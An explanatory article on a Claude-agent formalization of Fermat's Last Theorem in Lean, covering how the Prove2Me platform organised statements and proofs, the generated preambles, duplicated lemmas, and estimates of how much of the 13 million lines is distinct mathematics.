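# The 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem: its size, its structure, and whether others can read, reuse or merge it

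## What Anthropic released, and the terms needed to judge it

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it around 1637 in the margin of a copy of Diophantus's *Arithmetica*, adding that he had a proof too long for the margin. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which ran to 129 pages, in 1995. It relied on many earlier results and took months to verify, according to *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026).

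On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a version of this proof that a computer has checked down to the axioms of mathematics. Agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote it in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which definitions, theorems and proofs are written as code that a machine can check. The code is public and has about 13 million lines.

### What it means to formalize a known proof

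Formalizing a proof means rewriting an existing mathematical argument in a language like Lean, with every step spelled out so that a program can check it. It doesn't produce a new theorem. Anthropic contrasts this project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, saying that work produced new mathematics, while the novelty here is in the verification. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem, wrote in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9% sure the proof was correct, and he thinks most number theorists are 100% sure.

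There is still a case for checking the proof, because careful experts can miss things in one this long. Wiles presented a first version in three lectures in June 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed a year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to close it.

Formalizing a proof is laborious because a formal proof must include the obvious steps that a journal paper skips, and must prove the results that the paper cites unless someone has already formalized them. In an April talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) put the papers by Wiles and by Taylor and Wiles at around 150 pages, and the full proof with everything it depends on at 2,000 to 3,000. So most of the work of formalizing Fermat lies in the theorems that Wiles could cite, and most of the code probably deals with them.

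### Three lines of Lean

Here is a complete Lean file, much smaller than anything in Anthropic's code but with the same parts:

```lean
import Mathlib
def twice (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n + n
theorem twice_eq (n : ℕ) : twice n = 2 * n := by rw [twice, two_mul]
```

The first line is an import, which makes the contents of another file, or here a whole library, available to this one. The line beginning with `def` is a definition of `twice n` as n + n for any natural number n. The last line is a theorem, with its statement before the symbol `:=` and its proof after. The statement is that `twice n` equals 2 × n for every natural number n. In the proof, the command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces `twice n` with n + n, then uses the library theorem `two_mul` to replace 2 × n with n + n. Both sides are now the same, so the proof is complete.

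The `rw` command is a convenience that builds a full proof in which every logical step is explicit. Lean passes that proof to its kernel, the small core program that checks every step. A mistake in `rw`, or by whoever typed the line, cannot make the kernel accept a wrong proof unless the kernel itself has a fault. The kernel runs the same checks whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and whether the proof has one line or several thousand.

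An author who does not yet know how to prove a statement can write `sorry` after the `:=` in place of a proof. Lean gives a warning but lets later theorems use the result. People who plan large formalizations do this routinely, since it lets them check that the main argument follows from its lemmas before they prove the lemmas. A theorem that depends on a `sorry`, even indirectly, is still unproved.

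An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, which Mathlib also uses. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element out of any collection known to be non-empty. `Quot.sound` makes two related objects equal once one has decided to treat related objects as the same. Mathematicians generally find these uncontroversial, but an author can add more, and could even declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The list of axioms a theorem depends on, which Lean will print on request, therefore matters more than the length of the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document to the release, reports the three standard axioms and no `sorry`.

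The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the words in the statement mean what a reader takes them to mean. If the second line of the example had given the name `square` to n + n, and the third line had used that name, the kernel would still have accepted the file, so readers have to judge the definitions themselves.

This is easy for the final theorem in Anthropic's code. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the statement, which takes natural numbers n, a, b and c, assumes that n is at least 3 and the other three are positive, and concludes `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`. Anyone who has just read the three-line example can follow it. It uses only whole-number arithmetic, so no peculiar definition elsewhere in the 13 million lines can weaken it. The intermediate theorems don't have that protection, because they involve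 modular curves and Galois representations, which the agents often defined themselves. A definition with a familiar name may not have the standard meaning.

### Mathlib, and why definitions are hard

Mathlib, the library in the import line, is the main community library of mathematics in Lean. Its contributors wrote about 2.25 million lines over the eight and a half years to April 2026, and people review every contribution. According to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the plan of Buzzard's project, Mathlib contains most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and parts of several Masters-level courses, including the basic theory of elliptic curves and modular forms, two kinds of object central to Wiles's proof. It also contains a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, as a definition, but it lacked a proof and most of the theory needed for one.

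In the April talk, Buzzard argued that this machinery was the real obstacle to formalizing the proof with AI, because so much of it consists of definitions. The natural numbers take a couple of lines to define, but Mathlib's contributors needed many months of thought, experiment and review to define a Riemannian manifold, a curved space on which one can measure lengths and angles. Buzzard had asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, which his own proof needs, and got a wrong answer, then a less wrong one, then one that was nearly right. He pointed out that AI's successes up to then had all involved definitions that were short or already in Mathlib. He could not see a path to formalizing all of Fermat by 2029, and he challenged AI developers to start with a theorem that Barry Mazur proved in a 150-page paper in 1977.

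Four months later, on the fifth day of their run, Claude agents proved the case of Mazur's theorem needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, so the forecast about what AI could do was wrong. The worry about definitions still applies, but in a different form. The agents needed definitions that worked for their proof, while Mathlib's contributors spend months on a definition so that everybody can use it afterwards.

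### The run of August 2026

The run began in the early hours of 7 August 2026 and reached the final theorem at about 10 pm US Eastern time on 17 August. Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel and coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform for posting statements and submitting proofs. Tianyi Peng and Shuze Chen of DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, built the platform with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha (DAPLab, 2026). Peng, who is also a researcher at Anthropic, started the experiment. The model was an internal, general-purpose research model that Anthropic describes as "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1". It produced about six billion output tokens, which are the fragments of text that language models generate.

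Anthropic has not published a cost. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* got $300,000 by multiplying the number of tokens the model wrote by Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million. The article warns that this is an illustration, since a company pays less than list price to run its own model. The figure also leaves out the cost of the text the model read.

People contributed little during the run. According to Anthropic, they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Otherwise they offered encouragement or commented on priorities, in messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". One published excerpt starts from a human reviewer's remark about which of Mazur's arguments the code had followed, but the agents had finished that part about five hours earlier.

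The eleven days don't cover all the work behind the proof, some of which predates 7 August. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, but those attempts supplied about 7% of the final lines, excluding the machine-made boilerplate that opens many of the files. The agents also built on human work. They used Mathlib and adapted 106 files, with credit, from Buzzard's project and from flt-regular, an earlier human formalization of the theorem for regular primes, a large class of exponents.

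The mathematics itself follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. In outline it goes like this:

1. Suppose a counterexample exists whose exponent is a prime p. Its numbers give the coefficients of a particular elliptic curve, the Frey curve.
2. Mazur's work shows that the curve's mod p Galois representation, a record of how certain points on the curve move under the symmetries of algebraic numbers, does not break into smaller pieces.
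3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular: counting its points modulo different primes gives numbers that match the coefficients of a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. The argument starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem at the prime 3, moves to the prime 5 where 3 does not work, and depends on a step called R = T, which identifies two rings that mathematicians construct in quite different ways.
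4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then allows one to replace the modular form by another of level 2, the level being a whole number that measures its complexity. No form of the required kind exists at level 2, so the counterexample cannot exist either.

Buzzard, who compiled the code himself, reports on Xena that the repository's version of this argument covers only primes from 17 up. The smallest irregular prime is 37, so the proof for regular primes covers the smaller ones. The agents generally proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that the overall proof uses.

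### The Imperial project

Buzzard's own formalization, the Imperial project, aims to prove the same theorem but has a different purpose. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, gave him £1 million over five years. Funding began in October 2024, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the project's repository page, and the college gives September 2029 as the end date.

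Buzzard promised to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results of the 1980s in that time, not to prove it completely. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* allows the project to assume anything in print by 31 December 1989, including Mazur's theorem, but requires it to prove whatever else it needs. Buzzard also promised to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib through pull requests (proposed changes that reviewers read before anyone merges them) and to produce a dynamic document in which people can explore the modern proof.

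The Imperial project follows a modern route that Richard Taylor planned in discussions with Buzzard. It draws on two decades of improvements to the Taylor–Wiles method by Mark Kisin, Chandrashekhar Khare, Jean-Pierre Wintenberger and others, and it bypasses both the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and Ribet's theorem. The project also aims to prove a general version of the step that Anthropic's code proves only in a restricted form. Anthropic's proof follows an older route but goes further down, to the axioms, so it is not a finished version of Imperial's project.

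Buzzard's work in 2025 shows the difference in purpose. He and several collaborators proved that a certain space of automorphic forms (a broad family that includes modular forms) is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so his own rules allowed him to assume it. He proved it anyway because he wanted the objects involved to end up in Mathlib.

Buzzard has listed four reasons for formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem: to test what systems like Lean can do, to add ideas from the Langlands program (a set of open questions linking number theory to automorphic forms) to Lean, to let people explore the proof, and, less seriously, to check that the proof is right. Anthropic's release confirms that the proof is right and is an impressive demonstration of what systems like Lean can do. Whether it meets the other two aims depends on what people can do with the code.

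### What a judge of the code has to settle

To judge the proof's size, we first need to know how its files are divided into statements, proofs and definitions, and how one theorem refers to another. We can then ask how much of the 13 million lines is mathematics and how much is repetition or machine-generated settings. Until then, comparing its size with that of Mathlib or other large formal proofs means little.

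The next question is what the checking programs have established and what they leave to human judgement, since nobody is going to read 13 million lines. Even if the proof is correct, it may be hard to use. It also matters whether a mathematician can open the code and follow the argument, whether another project can import one of its theorems, whether that theorem will still compile after Lean and Mathlib have changed, and whether the maintainers of Mathlib or another shared library would accept any of it.

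## How the code is organised into statements, proofs and definitions

A Mathlib file usually covers a topic. It defines an object, proves some small lemmas about it and then proves the main theorems, with every proof directly below its statement. In Anthropic's code, theorem statements and their proofs are in separate files, and each theorem that other files use generally has its own file.

Ullrich (2026), a co-author of Lean 4, counted 60,475 Lean files in the repository, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib. The median file has 63 lines, while Mathlib's has 186. Ullrich thinks Prove2Me, the platform where agents submit their work, probably explains the difference.

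### From a lemma to a card

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a lemma about graphs as its running example. A graph here is a finite set of points, called vertices, with edges between some of them. A matrix A represents the graph as a square table with a row and a column for each vertex, with 1 or −1 where two vertices share an edge and 0 everywhere else. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ such that Ax = λx for some list x of numbers, one per vertex and not all zero. The lemma is that some vertex has at least as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue of A.

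On paper the proof takes a few lines. Let v be the vertex where x has its largest entry in absolute value. In row v of the equation Ax = λx, λ times that entry equals a sum of the entries at v's neighbours, each with a plus or minus sign. None of those entries is larger in absolute value than the one at v, so v has at least λ neighbours.

To put the lemma on Prove2Me, an agent posts a card, the platform's unit of work. The card carries a description in ordinary language, a list of imports, and the statement in Lean. Here is the statement, with explanatory comments added after the double dashes:

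```lean
theorem max_degree_ge_lambda_max
    {V : Type*} [Fintype V] [DecidableEq V]       -- a finite set V of vertices
    {A : Matrix V V ℝ} (hA : A.IsHermitian)       -- a symmetric matrix A
    (h_entries : ∀ u v : V,                       -- whose entries are all
      A u v = -1 ∨ A u v = 0 ∨ A u v = 1)         -- minus one, zero or one
    (adj : V → V → Prop) [DecidableRel adj]       -- which vertices are neighbours
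    (h_zero : ∀ u v : V, ¬ adj u v → A u v = 0)   -- non-neighbours have entry zero
    [Nonempty V] :                                -- there is at least one vertex
    ∃ v : V, hA.eigenvalues₀ ⟨0, Fintype.card_pos⟩  -- the largest eigenvalue is at most
      ≤ ((Finset.univ : Finset V).filter fun u => adj u v).card  -- v's neighbour count
    := by sorry
```

The platform requires every statement to end in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It accepts the card if the statement compiles under a fixed version of Lean and Mathlib, after which nobody can edit it.

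This statement describes a graph with a bare relation, `adj`, instead of Mathlib's own graph type, `SimpleGraph`. Chen and colleagues explain that this form applies directly to the subsets of a cube that the larger proof needs. A Mathlib reviewer might well prefer `SimpleGraph`, since other people's theorems use it, but on Prove2Me a statement only has to suit the proofs that will import it.

### Proofs and proof sketches

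The proof goes into a separate file, which must contain a theorem named `solution`. In Lean a statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type, much as 5 is an object of the type ℕ. The platform therefore accepts the proof if the type of `solution` exactly matches the type of the card's theorem, and the file contains no `sorry` and no new axioms. A card can have several proofs by different agents. An agent can also disprove a card by submitting a `solution` whose type is the negation of the statement.

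A proof may import other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet, which lets agents divide up a large argument. Chen and colleagues call a proof that imports other cards a proof sketch. Their example is the theorem Hao Huang used to settle the Sensitivity Conjecture in 2019. Huang proved that in any set of more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube, some corner has at least √n neighbours that are also in the set.

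Huang's proof uses a matrix with entries −1, 0 and 1 that matches the edges of the cube. Half of its eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n. Deleting the corners outside the set removes fewer than half of the rows, along with the matching columns. Cauchy's interlace theorem limits how far the eigenvalues can fall when this happens, and it follows that the largest one is still at least √n. The lemma about neighbours then gives the result. The sketch on Prove2Me begins by importing these ingredients:

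```lean
import Theorems.Thm_cauchy_interlacing_sorted     -- Cauchy's interlace theorem
import Theorems.Thm_huang_matrix_spectrum_sorted  -- the eigenvalues of Huang's matrix
import Theorems.Thm_max_degree_ge_lambda_max      -- the lemma about neighbours
import Theorems.Thm_huangMatrix_entry_abs         -- the matrix matches the cube's edges
import Definitions.Def_Hypercube                  -- the cube
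```

Files prefixed `Thm_` hold statements, and those prefixed `Def_` hold definitions. An agent's working copy has a third folder for solutions, but a sketch imports only statements and definitions.

The sketch contains no `sorry`, but the statements it imports may end in one. It therefore proves that Huang's theorem holds if the imported statements do. Each unproved statement becomes a separate task that an agent can work on without downloading the larger theorem. When agents have proved all of them, the platform marks the larger theorem as proved too.

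The cards and the imports between them form the dependency graph. It must have no cycles, because if two proofs each assumed the other's theorem, neither theorem would be proved.

### The same pattern in the Fermat code

The top of the Fermat tree is a card called `fermat_last_theorem`. Asher reproduces the statement, which looks like this with the ending that Prove2Me requires:

```lean
theorem fermat_last_theorem
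    (n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n)                                -- an exponent of at least 3
    (a b c : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)  -- three positive numbers
    : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by sorry
```

Under the platform's naming convention, the file for Fermat's Last Theorem would be `Theorems.Thm_fermat_last_theorem`. According to Anthropic's published run log, the proof of the theorem's card is a sketch that depends on one other card, `FLT.fermatLastTheorem`, which depends on further cards. Once an agent had proved the last open statement in the tree, the platform marked one card after another as proved and reached the top within seconds.

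The released code has 29,511 proof files. If each one has a matching statement file, that makes 59,022, which leaves about 1,450 of Ullrich's 60,475 files for definitions, code adapted from human projects and anything else. About half the files would then contain only a statement, so the median of 63 lines is a poor guide to the length of a typical proof. Some proofs are very long. One agent reported that the platform had accepted its 7,300-line proof of a single theorem.

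According to a commenter in a Hacker News thread started by jlebar (2026), the repository's `Theorems` folder holds so many files that GitHub's website does not show those past the letter A. The commenter recommends downloading the repository and opening its `index.html` page in a browser. Anthropic also supplies `PROOF-PATH.md`, which records how strong a version of each famous theorem the code proves.

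Definitions need files of their own because many statements share them. Judging by an agent's notes, one definition in the Fermat tree, `CerednikDrinfeld_OmegaOrdAt`, seems to record how many times a function vanishes at a point of a certain p-adic space. If a definition describes the wrong object, every statement that imports it is also about the wrong object, and Lean cannot detect the mistake.

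To guard against this, public projects on Prove2Me require a person to confirm the goal, the definitions it uses and the main intermediate results, one statement at a time, before agents start work. In the Fermat run, the agents checked one another's statements instead. This matters mainly to anyone who wants to use an intermediate theorem.

Because nobody can edit a card, an agent that finds a mistake has to post a corrected version and connect the proofs to it. Chen and colleagues give an example from the Sensitivity Conjecture, where one agent disproved a statement called `gotsman_linial` and another replaced it with `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which added a missing boundary case. The Fermat log has similar episodes. On 15 August, agents found a false statement at 10:10, and by 12:54 they had corrected it and proved the whole branch above it. The labels in that entry include "ed.3" and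 "v6", so some statements had probably gone through several versions.

Agents also sometimes rearranged the tree. The number of proved theorems in it fell on the seventh day because they had changed the dependencies, but no work was lost. By the end they had proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, about 800 more than the final theorem uses.

### What the separation buys

Large Lean projects usually divide the work by writing the main files with `sorry` in the gaps and letting people fill them in. Chen and colleagues argue that this breaks down with many agents. When an agent changes a file, even just inside a proof, Lean recompiles every file that depends on it. Agents editing the same files also interfere with one another. A project can require pull requests instead, but then a person or a coordinating agent has to merge them one at a time, which becomes the bottleneck.

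Separate statement files avoid much of this. On the platform, files that use the neighbour lemma import its statement, which never changes, so an agent can submit or replace a proof without forcing anything else to recompile. The platform can also check thousands of proofs in any order, since each proof compiles against only the statements it imports.

Agents also use the graph to choose what to attempt next. An agent can look for a "leaf", an open statement at the edge of the tree, and judge how hard it is before starting. These estimates could be badly wrong. On the fourth day, an agent examined a lemma that another had marked as taking days and realised that the suggested proof used Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early.

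The agents in Anthropic's failed earlier attempts did not have Prove2Me, and they lost track of the project after some early success. DAPLab, the lab behind the platform, says they also duplicated work, and blames the lack of a shared graph. This explanation is plausible because a language model can keep only a limited amount of text in view at a time, and the state of a project with thousands of open statements will not fit. Anthropic says the graph was particularly useful against this kind of memory loss because the record of the project no longer depended on what any agent remembered.

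The platform's share of the success is harder to judge. DAPLab has an obvious interest in the answer, and neither it nor Anthropic has published a comparison that keeps the model the same and changes only the platform. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me formalized a textbook in 151,000 lines, while an earlier swarm that worked through a central code repository needed 30,000 agent runs to produce 130,000 lines. They do not treat this as a controlled experiment, because the six agents used newer models and a different book. The failed Fermat attempts are better evidence because the goal was the same, but they don't settle the question either.

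### Why agents proved the same lemmas again

Most proofs need small facts along the way, which an agent can state and prove as helper lemmas inside the proof file. The Fermat code has about 533,000 helper lemmas, roughly 18 for every theorem with its own card. Other agents' proofs import statement files, not proof files, so they cannot use these lemmas directly. An agent that needs the same fact elsewhere has to post it as a new card or prove it again.

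Proving a fact again is often easier than creating a card for it. A new card needs a description and has to wait for the platform to accept it, and other agents will usually want to check that it is true. If the proof takes only six lines, writing it again is quicker, but the repetition makes more work for whoever later has to read or maintain the code.

Prove2Me encourages reuse. Agents have instructions to search for an existing statement before they post a new one, and contributors earn credit when other proofs import their statements. But the search covers only the descriptions on cards, so an agent can use it to find a theorem but not a helper lemma inside another proof. The agent with the 7,300-line proof finished that step in just over two hours, mostly because an argument it had written two days earlier contained the hard part "in disguise". An agent that hadn't written the earlier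 argument might not have found it and might have had to start from nothing.

DAPLab lists duplicated work among the failings of the early attempts, but the successful run also duplicated helper lemmas. According to Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published, each card "was proved in isolation", and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of declarations found elsewhere. This repetition doesn't make the proof any less valid, but someone who wants to improve a common lemma, or repair it after a change in Lean, may have to make the same edit in many places.

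### Generated preambles

Many proof files begin with machine-made boilerplate, called the generated preamble. They need it because a Lean proof depends on more than the theorems it names. Lean also uses facts that come in automatically with imported files, and two kinds of these facts matter here.

An instance is a declaration that a type has a certain structure, for example that the integers form a ring. When an author writes `a + b`, Lean searches the available instances to determine what `+` means for those objects. A simp lemma is a theorem labelled for use by `simp`, a command that simplifies an expression by repeatedly applying labelled theorems until none fits. Both save a great deal of typing, but a new import can change how an old proof that relies on them runs.

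Suppose a file defines `twice n` as `n + n`, and a proof in it calls `simp` and then uses `rw [twice]` to unfold the definition. If the file later imports another in which `twice n = 2 * n` is a simp lemma, `simp` will replace `twice n` with `2 * n`, and `rw [twice]` will fail because there is no `twice n` left to unfold. The proof will no longer compile, even though the mathematics is still correct.

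In a human-written library, people notice such clashes and agree on which instances and simp lemmas everybody should have. The Fermat agents worked separately and often defined their own objects, so proofs that compiled on their own could easily have interfered with one another once combined. The generated preambles prevent this by switching off instances and simp lemmas within each file, so that each proof's environment, in Claude's words, "holds still". For example, the line `attribute [-simp] twice_eq` switches off a simp lemma called `twice_eq`, and there is an equivalent command for instances.

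This is a sensible way to preserve tens of thousands of finished proofs, though the preambles take up 31% of the code's bytes and contain no mathematics. They also make each proof depend on its own settings, so anyone who moves a proof into another project will probably have to copy its preamble too or rewrite the steps that rely on it.

### From separate cards to one Lean project

When Prove2Me marked the final theorem as proved, Lean had not yet checked the whole proof in one place. Prove2Me had compiled each proof against statements that ended in `sorry`, and relied on its own records to determine which cards were proved. An agent pointed this out to the team within half an hour and recommended saying "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check" until somebody had compiled everything again elsewhere.

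Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform on the morning of 18 August. The next day they built the whole tree as a single Lean project, in which the proofs replace the `sorry` placeholders and Lean itself can list the axioms that the final theorem depends on.

Files that compile separately can still conflict when combined. For instance, every proof submitted to Prove2Me declares a theorem called `solution`, and Lean cannot load two files together if they declare the same name, so the team had to keep thousands of these names apart. The agent had expected about a week of "de-duplication work" before the files would build as one project. It took two days, and the copied helper lemmas are still in the released code, so the work was probably resolving name clashes rather than removing repeated code.

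The single project loses part of the benefit of the separation. For Lean to confirm that the final theorem depends on no `sorry`, each theorem and everything that uses it must be connected to the theorem's real proof. By the rule Chen and colleagues describe, editing a proof deep in the released tree should make Lean recompile every file that depends on it.

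## What the 13 million lines consist of

The 13 million lines include everything in the repository's Lean files: statements, proofs, definitions, and the preambles that switch off settings. They don't include Mathlib. Many of the lines repeat others, so there is less distinct material than 13 million lines, and the published figures can be used to estimate roughly how much less.

### Counting the lines

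Anyone who has downloaded the repository with Git can count its Lean files and their lines with two commands:

```sh
git ls-files '*.lean' | wc -l                      # the number of Lean files
git ls-files -z '*.lean' | xargs -0 cat | wc -l    # the number of lines in them
```

The command `git ls-files` lists only files that belong to the repository, so it leaves out the copy of Mathlib that building the project puts in the same folder. The `.lean` filter excludes the web pages in Anthropic's repository. Non-Lean files had inflated an estimate of the size of another Lean project, on equational theories. In *Project language stats* (Srinivas and Monticone, 2025), Srinivas thought that project had passed 4,000 files, but Monticone counted only 1,307 in Lean, and most of the rest were in Python.

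In Monticone's count, the Lean files had 140,193 lines of code, 14,723 blank lines and 8,182 lines of comments, so the full total is 16% higher than the total for code alone. Comments should add almost nothing to the Fermat repository's totals, because Anthropic removed the agents' notes before release, but those totals may still include blank lines.

The line count also depends on whether it includes code that the main theorem doesn't use. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3.2 million lines of Lean, excluding comments, for its proof of a theorem about three-dimensional spaces. Keeping only what the final theorem depends on removed an eighth of the code, leaving 2.8 million lines. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a Lean library on finite groups with 994,000 lines, more than 10% of which are not needed for either of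 its two main theorems. The paper therefore warns against treating the size of a repository as the size of a proof.

Agents proved about 30,300 theorems for Fermat on Prove2Me, and Anthropic had already cut the release down to the 29,511 in the final theorem's dependency tree. But Anthropic removed only whole cards, so if an agent wrote a helper lemma and then found another way to finish the proof, the unused lemma may still be in the file.

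### Why the published totals differ

| Quantity | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the version checked in August | about 13 million | Anthropic |
| The same, without generated boilerplate | about 10.5 million | Anthropic |
| Lines in the code Buzzard compiled | over 13.4 million | Xena |
| Lines, about two weeks after the run | 13.5 million | Claude, quoted by Anthropic |
| Files, about two weeks after the run | 60,474 | Claude, quoted by Anthropic |
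| Files, the day after the release | 60,475 | Ullrich |
| Theorems proved on the platform | about 30,300 | Anthropic |
| Theorems the final theorem uses | 29,511 | Anthropic |
| Helper lemmas inside the proof files | about 533,000 | Anthropic |

The three line counts could all describe the same code. If the true number were 13.46 million, for example, Buzzard's "over 13.4 million" would be accurate, and Claude's 13.5 million and Anthropic's 13 million would both be correct roundings.

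Rounding probably explains most of the gap. The code also changed after the run, when the team moved it to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib and altered 7,620 proof files. This may have added some lines, but adding 450,000 would have taken about 60 per altered file, which is a lot for a repair. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture on AI and mathematics, gives "some fourteen million lines", probably also because of rounding.

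Anthropic gives a total of 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without the generated boilerplate. The boilerplate is therefore about 2.5 million lines, or 19% of the code. If the total was closer to 13.5 million, the boilerplate is about 3 million lines, or 22%.

The averages below use 13 million, since that is the total Anthropic pairs with the counts of theorems and helper lemmas.

### Lines per theorem

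The 13 million lines contain 29,511 theorems, an average of about 440 lines per theorem, or 356 without boilerplate. Each theorem comes with about 18 helper lemmas. Together, the theorems and helper lemmas make about 562,500 named results, with about 19 lines of non-boilerplate code each, so the code consists mainly of many fairly short results. The line averages are slightly too high because they include the lines in definition files.

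The average file has about 215 lines, but the median in Ullrich's count is only 63. The shorter half of the files therefore contains at most about 1.9 million lines, and the longer half contains at least 11.1 million, or 85% of the code. The shorter half probably consists mostly of statement files. The more than 900 files with over 1,500 lines each make up only 1.5% of the files but contain at least a tenth of the code.

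The number of helper lemmas depends partly on style. A Lean author who needs a small fact can state it as a separate lemma or prove it inside a longer proof with the command `have`. For example, the fact `twice n = 2 * n` could be a lemma called `twice_eq` or a `have` step that nothing outside the proof can use. *Lean Census* (2026), a study of AI-written Lean libraries, counts these inline steps separately from theorems. The same mathematics would have produced fewer helper lemmas if the agents had used `have` more often.

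The number of theorems also depends on how they are counted. van Doorn (2025) explains that the count on Mathlib's website includes some theorems that Lean generates automatically. For example, the label `to_additive` makes Lean generate a theorem about addition from the matching theorem about multiplication, so writing one theorem adds two to the count. Searching the source code for the word `theorem` would miss the generated theorems, as well as facts declared as instances. van Doorn notes that the source code alone gives no easy way to tell which instances are proofs and which are data. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 533,000, so a recount by another method could give a noticeably different number.

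### Who wrote the lines

Claude wrote nearly all of the code, some of it before the eleven-day run. Anthropic traces 7% of the non-boilerplate lines to the failed earlier attempts, which is roughly 735,000 lines.

Anthropic gives no line count for the 106 files adapted from the Imperial project and flt-regular, but they can only be a small part of the code. If they are average length, they contain about 23,000 lines. Even at 1,500 lines each, they would contain 159,000, or 1.5% of the non-boilerplate code.

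These files matter more than their length suggests. According to Claude, the code for deformation rings and Taylor–Wiles patching comes partly from the Imperial project's files, and the R = T step at the centre of Wiles's argument relies on both. The agents wrote the code for the opening reduction themselves, but they followed the Imperial project's blueprint. A line count doesn't measure this influence or the proof's reliance on Mathlib, which supplies the basic theory for everything else.

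That leaves at least 9.6 million non-boilerplate lines from the August run, or about 870,000 a day. The model produced about six billion tokens in that time, roughly 600 for each of those lines. A line of Lean is perhaps a few dozen tokens long, so most of the output must have been reasoning, messages between agents and failed attempts.

### Boilerplate and copies

Everything known about repetition in the code comes from Claude. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked it how its proof compared with the Imperial project's work and what might keep the proof out of Mathlib, and then published parts of the answer. Buzzard's line count and Ullrich's file count agree with Claude's totals, but neither of them measured repetition. Claude's figures are at least unflattering to its own work, and anyone with the repository can check them. They are:

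- Generated preambles make up 31% of the code's bytes.
- About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are verbatim copies of declarations found elsewhere in the code.
- About 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files also appear, with identical wording, in another proof file.
- One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

The first three shares cannot be added together, because each is a fraction of something different and some of them overlap. Their sum of 91% therefore does not mean that only 9% of the code, or about 1.2 million lines, is original.

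Preambles make up 31% of the bytes but only about 19% of the lines, so the average preamble line must be nearly twice as long as the average line elsewhere. With a total of 13.5 million lines, it would be about 1.6 times as long. The extra length may come from lines that switch off several lemmas at once. The 19% figure is the right one for subtracting preambles from a line count.

The other two shares overlap, because copying a whole lemma copies its statement too. But a statement can also recur without its proof. Suppose two agents both need `twice_eq`:

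```lean
-- in one proof file
theorem twice_eq (n : ℕ) : twice n = 2 * n := by rw [twice, two_mul]
-- in another proof file
theorem twice_eq (n : ℕ) : twice n = 2 * n := by unfold twice; omega
```

The two declarations have identical statements, so the pair adds one to the number of repeated statements. The second declaration as a whole is not a verbatim copy, because its proof is different, so Claude's share of copied lines presumably leaves it out.

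### How much distinct material remains

Without boilerplate and copied lines, the proof is probably about 8 million lines long. Removing the boilerplate leaves 10.5 million lines. Copied lines make up a fifth of the proof files. Nobody has published the total length of those files, but it is probably between 11 and 13 million lines, because the statement files are mostly short. That means subtracting another 2.2 to 2.6 million copied lines from the 10.5 million.

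This estimate assumes that the copied lines don't include any preambles. That seems right, because Claude describes the copies as declarations, and a command that switches off a lemma doesn't declare anything. The estimate also assumes that Claude didn't count the originals as copies. If it did, the subtraction removed the originals too, and they have to be added back. In the extreme case, where each repeated declaration appears exactly twice, half of the lines subtracted as copies are originals, and the estimate rises to about 9.5 million. So between 60% and 75% of the code is neither boilerplate nor a verbatim copy.

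A similar calculation for statements gives about 320,000 distinct helper lemmas out of 533,000, so about 213,000 are repeats. If these repeats contained all the copied lines, they would average only 10 to 12 lines each, compared with 19 for a named result. Either the repeated lemmas were shorter than most or the agents often found different proofs for them, and both are likely.

The lemma that appears in more than 300 files adds very little to the total. At 19 lines each, 300 copies come to 5,700 lines, or 0.04% of the code. It would take about 700 lemmas repeated that often to account for all the repetition. Most of it probably comes from a much larger number of lemmas that each appear in a few files.

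Eight million lines probably still overstates the amount of distinct mathematics, because Claude's figures cover only word-for-word repetition. If one agent writes `twice_eq` for a number `n` and another writes it for a number `m`, the two statements mean the same thing, but a search for verbatim copies will miss the match. Proof files also repeat some of the text in statement files. On Prove2Me, each proof file restates its card's theorem under the name `solution`. If the release keeps that arrangement, all 29,511 statements appear at least twice. Claude's figure for repeated statements doesn't include these copies, because it covers only repetition among proof files.

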